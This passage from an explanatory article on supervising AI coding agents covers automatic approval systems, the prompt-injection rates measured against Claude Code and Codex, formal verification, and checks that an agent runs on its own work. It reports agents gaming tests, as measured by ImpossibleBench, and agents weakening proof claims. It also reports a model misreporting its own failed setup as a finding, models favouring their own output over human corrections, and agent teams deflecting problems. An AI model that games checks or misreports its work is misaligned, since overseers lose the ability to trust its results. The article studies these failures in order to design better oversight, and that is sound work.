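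Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions. Auto-review refused about 1% of the requests it handled but only 0.07% of all actions, so its rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's. It correctly refused 90.3% of the overreaching actions that OpenAI invented, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions.

Auto-review receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. It interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. If routine actions keep triggering reviews, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

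Qwen Code works more like Claude Code, with a fast check followed by a slower one. Its approver reviews every command the agent runs and, like Claude Code's, does not receive the results of earlier actions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without auto mode or Auto-review, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of Claude Code's advantage therefore came from the agent model, and Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

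### Whether automatic approval makes people stop watching

An automatic approver might lead people to pay less attention. Many drivers looked away more as they got used to partial automation, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, which gives people fewer reasons to look. Misunderstandings of the task are one of the main reasons developers step in, and an approver that blocks dangerous actions may not detect them.

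Anthropic replies that many people had already stopped checking. By June 2026, before the default changed, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. For these users, auto mode adds a check they did not have before.

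A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose careful reviewers miss 5% of overreaching actions, inattentive ones miss 86% (as in the August experiment), and auto mode misses 17%. Switching everyone to auto mode would then reduce the total number missed unless careful reviewers had been handling more than about 85% of those actions. A share that high seems unlikely, given approval rates of 93% or more and so many broad rules.

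Even so, the switch could leave a careful developer worse off. They can keep auto mode for routine work and add ask rules for important commands, such as those that touch the shop's database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

None of these tests followed developers before and after they switched to auto mode, so it remains unknown how much less they watch.

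## Agents that verify their own work

An automatic approver checks whether an action is allowed, not whether the work is correct. Auto mode would let the web shop's faulty export fix through, and someone would still have to find the row of totals. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers using GitHub Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Self-verification, in which an agent tests, proves or reviews its own work before handing it over, could save some of that time.

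### Tests, proofs and model reviews

In the simplest design, the agent runs its work and compares the result with what should happen. It edits the export code, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages, edits again, and hands over the work once every test passes. Instead of tests, it can use a reference, such as an existing program whose output people already accept. If the shop wanted the same export in a new programming language, the agent could run both versions on 10,000 stored orders and compare the results. A reference is less useful for a bug fix, because the output is supposed to change and someone has to decide which changes are right.

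A proof can also cover inputs that nobody has tried. It starts with a formal specification, a mathematically precise statement of what the program must do. The agent writes a proof, in a language such as Lean or Rocq, that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. If the checker rejects a step, the agent repairs the proof, or repairs the program if it doesn't meet the specification.

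Suppose the shop's specification requires one exported row for each item in an order and no other rows. The agent could not prove that its faulty fix meets this requirement, because the fix violates it for older orders, and the failed attempt could lead the agent to the row of totals. But if the specification required one exported row for each stored row, the proof would succeed even though the export would still list the total as an item.

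In a model review, a second model or a fresh session of the same one receives the request and the diff, then returns any objections. The agent revises the code until the reviewer has no more objections. The reviewer can raise points that no test or specification covers, such as what a deleted line was for. But it has no fixed standard to apply, and it may make the same assumptions as the agent.

### How many errors remain after a passed check

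Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 20 of them wrong. A check with a catch rate of 80% flags 16 of the 20. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags four of the 80 correct pieces of work. That leaves 80 pieces that pass, of which four are wrong, so the error rate after a passed check is 5%. In general, it is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the error rate before the check, *d* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The top line is the share of all work that is wrong but passes, and the bottom line is the share that passes.

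Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from misunderstandings that the checker shares. The checker catches none of these errors and 80% of the rest, so *d* falls to 40%. Of the 88 pieces that pass, 12 are then wrong, or about 14%.

The table shows how much human review each check saves, assuming that people correctly handle everything the check flags but catch only 70% of the errors in unflagged work.

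| Arrangement | Pieces people review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic check, people review everything | 100 | 6 |
| *d* = 80%, people review flagged work | 20 | 4 |
| *d* = 40%, people review flagged work | 12 | 12 |
| *d* = 40%, people review flagged work and 84 of the 88 pieces that passed | 96 | 4 |

With the weaker check, people would have to review almost everything to get down to four errors, so the saving falls from 80 reviews to four. A team that measured only the hours it saved would still choose this check, because it flags less and so appears to save more time.

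The cost-of-checking rule can show whether work that has passed a check still needs human review. If a review takes 10 minutes and catches 70% of errors, reviewing unchecked work is worthwhile when an error found later takes at least 71 minutes longer to fix. That threshold rises to 4.8 hours for work that has passed the stronger check and 1.75 hours for work that has passed the weaker one.

These figures are for a single attempt, but an agent usually tries again after a failure. On a task it cannot do, each attempt still has a 20% chance of passing the stronger check. If the attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 10 will pass. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such tasks are common. It is therefore safer to limit the number of attempts and then give the task to a person.

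### Conditions for replacing a human check

Self-verification can replace a person's check, instead of just coming before it, if five conditions hold:

- Checking takes less effort than the work, including any time people spend preparing the check.
- The check does not depend on the agent's own understanding of the task.
- It covers what the user wants.
- The agent cannot alter it.
- People can reverse the errors that slip through.

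Writing a formal specification to check an agent's work often takes too much effort for small jobs. If a developer needs three hours to write and test one, and it saves a 10-minute review on 80% of tasks, the developer recovers that time only after 23 similar tasks. For a single bug fix, reading the diff is faster.

The share of errors a check catches depends on how independent it is, how much it covers and how well it is protected from tampering. An error does less damage when it is easy to undo, so a team can accept a weaker check in those cases.

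The automatic check also only has to be as good as the human check it replaces. People can be poor reviewers of code. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A project from October 2026 comes close to meeting all five conditions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude models proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company.

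The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. The researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test checks only the inputs it tries, while the matching specification requires that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash. There are far more such inputs than any computer could test.

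Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Along the way it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

The specifications came from existing tests, so they did not depend on Claude's understanding of the libraries. Claude also could not get a bad proof accepted by explaining it persuasively. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that a model can invent nonsense without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. The proofs apply to compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they do not rely on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

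Agents that verify their own work save experts a lot of time. seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code, but proving it correct took 20 person-years.

The main weakness of the proofs is their limited coverage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to 239 points where a fuzz test passes data to a library, within a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of the program's built-in checks. They do not show that the output is right, so an image library could still qualify if it displayed every photograph incorrectly. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof, and users of those libraries benefit only if they install the fixed version.

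Claude also proved a stronger result, that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows the published standard for its data format. This was possible because people had already written down what the code should do, whereas the shop has no such standard for its exports.

### What people still have to check

With a proof that a program meets its specification, people can review the specification and the assumptions behind it instead of the program, which can reduce how much they have to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol. One agent wrote the specifications with guidance from people, and other agents wrote the proofs by themselves. The system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

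The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify what is being proved and describe how the processor behaves. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read the trusted lines in 130 hours but would need about 16 years of full-time work to read the proofs.

Mathematics can need even less human supervision. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The theorem's statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. When Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, experts needed months to verify his 129 pages.

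Most software has no such agreed statement, and an agent that writes its own specification can get it wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) distinguish two ways this happens. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it benefits if customers worry about these problems. Most of their examples, however, come from other researchers.

One way self-verification can fail is that the agent proves something about a simplified model of the program, and the model is wrong. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially returned the textbook description of Etcd's method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

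A specification can also fail to express what the user wants. In one experiment, researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. When the model translated the claim into Lean, it specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

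Having another model check the specification helps only partly. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that other models had written.

People can test a specification without reading the proof. They can confirm that at least one real case satisfies its assumptions, which would have exposed the error with 3^*x*. They can also apply the specification to a program they know is broken. The shop's specification is too weak if it accepts an export that lists the total as an item. Tolmach and Klaus suggest testing a model of a program by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some errors with little effort, though it does not prove that the two always behave alike.

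Keles (2026) is optimistic about these methods but points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use "formally verified" to mean many things. A buyer should ask which property the developer has proved, and for which version of the software.

### Rebuilding games against the original program

Comparing work with a reference can be almost as strong a check as a proof. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). Rebuilding a game's code used to take teams of volunteers years, because a published game contains only machine code, not the source code its programmers wrote.

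In the strictest form of this work, the agent writes source code for one function of the game, compiles it and compares the resulting instructions with the original. If they differ, it edits the code and tries again. If they match exactly, the rebuilt function behaves the same as the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) says this automatic comparison is why the work suits AI agents.

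The check is independent because the original game was finished long before the agent started, and a wrong attempt does no damage. But a function with meaningless names can match perfectly, so a match does not show that the new source code is readable, which matters to anyone who wants to modify the game. A match also does not cover everything the volunteers valued. The site decomp.dev, which served these projects, announced in October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

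Few jobs give an agent a finished original to check its work against, and even those that do can leave questions for people to answer. In the project that rewrote six programs in another language, the user still had to decide what would count as success.

### Code that passes its tests but is unfit to merge

Ordinary tests cover much less than a complete reference. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite two studies in which agents' code changes passed the tests but did not work. Code that works can still be unacceptable, for example because it duplicates something the project already has or is too hard to maintain.

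SWE-bench is a standard set of real problems from open-source projects, and an agent succeeds if its code passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR showed passing solutions to people who maintain some of those projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

The agents were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, they also couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments. But the result shows that the error rate after a passed check depends heavily on what counts as an error. If the user wants code the team can keep, a check that tests only whether the code works will miss many failures.

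A team can add automatic checks for some of these qualities, such as formatting and duplicated code. Testing whether a change fits the project's plans is harder, because a maintainer may reject it for a reason they never wrote down.

### Agents that exploit the check

An agent that can see or edit its tests may pass them without doing the task. In the shop, it could change the expected number of rows in a failing test, or write code that gives the right answer only for the order in the test.

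In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured how often coding agents put passing tests ahead of following instructions. They changed the tests in standard coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. On one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently. The tasks were also designed to tempt agents to cheat, so the figure does not measure how often they cheat in ordinary work.

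Even occasional exploitation of a check can undo much of its benefit. In the earlier example, the stronger check flagged 16 errors. Suppose the agent properly repairs half of them and gets the other eight to pass without fixing them. All 100 pieces of work then pass, but 12 are wrong, and people have no flags to help them find the errors.

Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the claim it is proving. DeepMind's system counters this by accepting only proofs of the approved specification.

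Software teams can take the same precaution by keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them. The agent can still tailor its code to the tests it can read, so a team might hide some tests and run them only at the end. Hidden tests work best if the agent receives little detail about why it failed, because with enough attempts it could use that detail to work out what they contain. However, withholding detail also makes it harder for an honest agent to find its mistake.

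### Models that review their own work

A review by the same model is easy to set up, but the reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on work its own staff do, including research, data analysis and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

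Rechecking the data might not have exposed this mistake, because the data agreed with the report. The reviewer needed to ask whether the experiment was set up properly.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any of the tasks. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that reviews its own work with that preference is likely to pass its errors and object to a person's corrections. The tasks come from a single organisation, but they include open-ended judgement, where tests and proofs are least available.

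Giving the reviewer different criteria may help. After simpler automatic checks flagged 33 of their 210 survey responses, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to look for suspicious ones. When the model followed the researchers' own protocol, it flagged 14 responses, all of them among the 33. When it used criteria it had drafted without seeing the protocol, it flagged nine, five of them new. People then examined all 38 flagged responses and excluded seven. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the five new ones were among those seven, so the model's own criteria may not have found any additional real problems.

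Adding reviewers does not guarantee a better check. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

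Adding a second reviewer could make review less effective. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, which is less than the 60% one careful reviewer would catch alone.

Making responsibility or standards explicit did help in the study. Teams acted more safely when the researchers named one agent as safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification for the others. A software team could similarly make one reviewing agent responsible for a particular risk, such as changes to stored data, and tell it what evidence to look for. As with OrchVis, a person still needs to check what the coordinating agent writes.

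### Where people should check instead

If an agent's own checks work well, people can stop reading most of its output and spend some of the time saved on what those checks depend on. For the shop, that means agreeing before the agent starts on which orders the export must handle, including old, refunded and empty ones. The agent can draft the list, but someone who knows the business should look for missing cases. Ten minutes spent on the list could protect every later change to the export, not just the one change covered by ten minutes of reading a diff.

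People also need to spot-check a random sample of the work that passed, because an agent's own record doesn't include the errors its checks missed. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no errors in 60 pieces of work would suggest a true error rate below 5%. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the sample has to grow to about 86 for the same result. A team can measure the automatic check's catch rate more directly by planting known errors and counting how many it flags.

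People can check part of an agent's output to estimate how accurate the rest is. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible bugs in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. That estimate is too high if the reviewers chose the most worrying reports first. Because they looked only at bugs the model had reported, their results can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

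A team that reviews a sample of an agent's work should include more of the work where the agent's own checks are weakest. That might mean code that needed many attempts to pass its tests, changes to the tests themselves, or tasks unlike those the team has sampled before. But the team should choose part of the sample at random, or it will find errors only where it already expects them.

Basic chart-making is one task that people can supervise less closely. Epoch AI dropped it from its tests because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. An unacceptable chart is usually easy to spot and redo.

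Irreversible steps need human review for longer than other steps. If 5% of the work that passes the agent's own checks is still wrong and an error would take 40 hours to repair, a human review that catches 70% of errors saves an average of 84 minutes of repair time. The agent can write and test the shop's database command by itself, but a person should confirm which database the command will erase before it runs.
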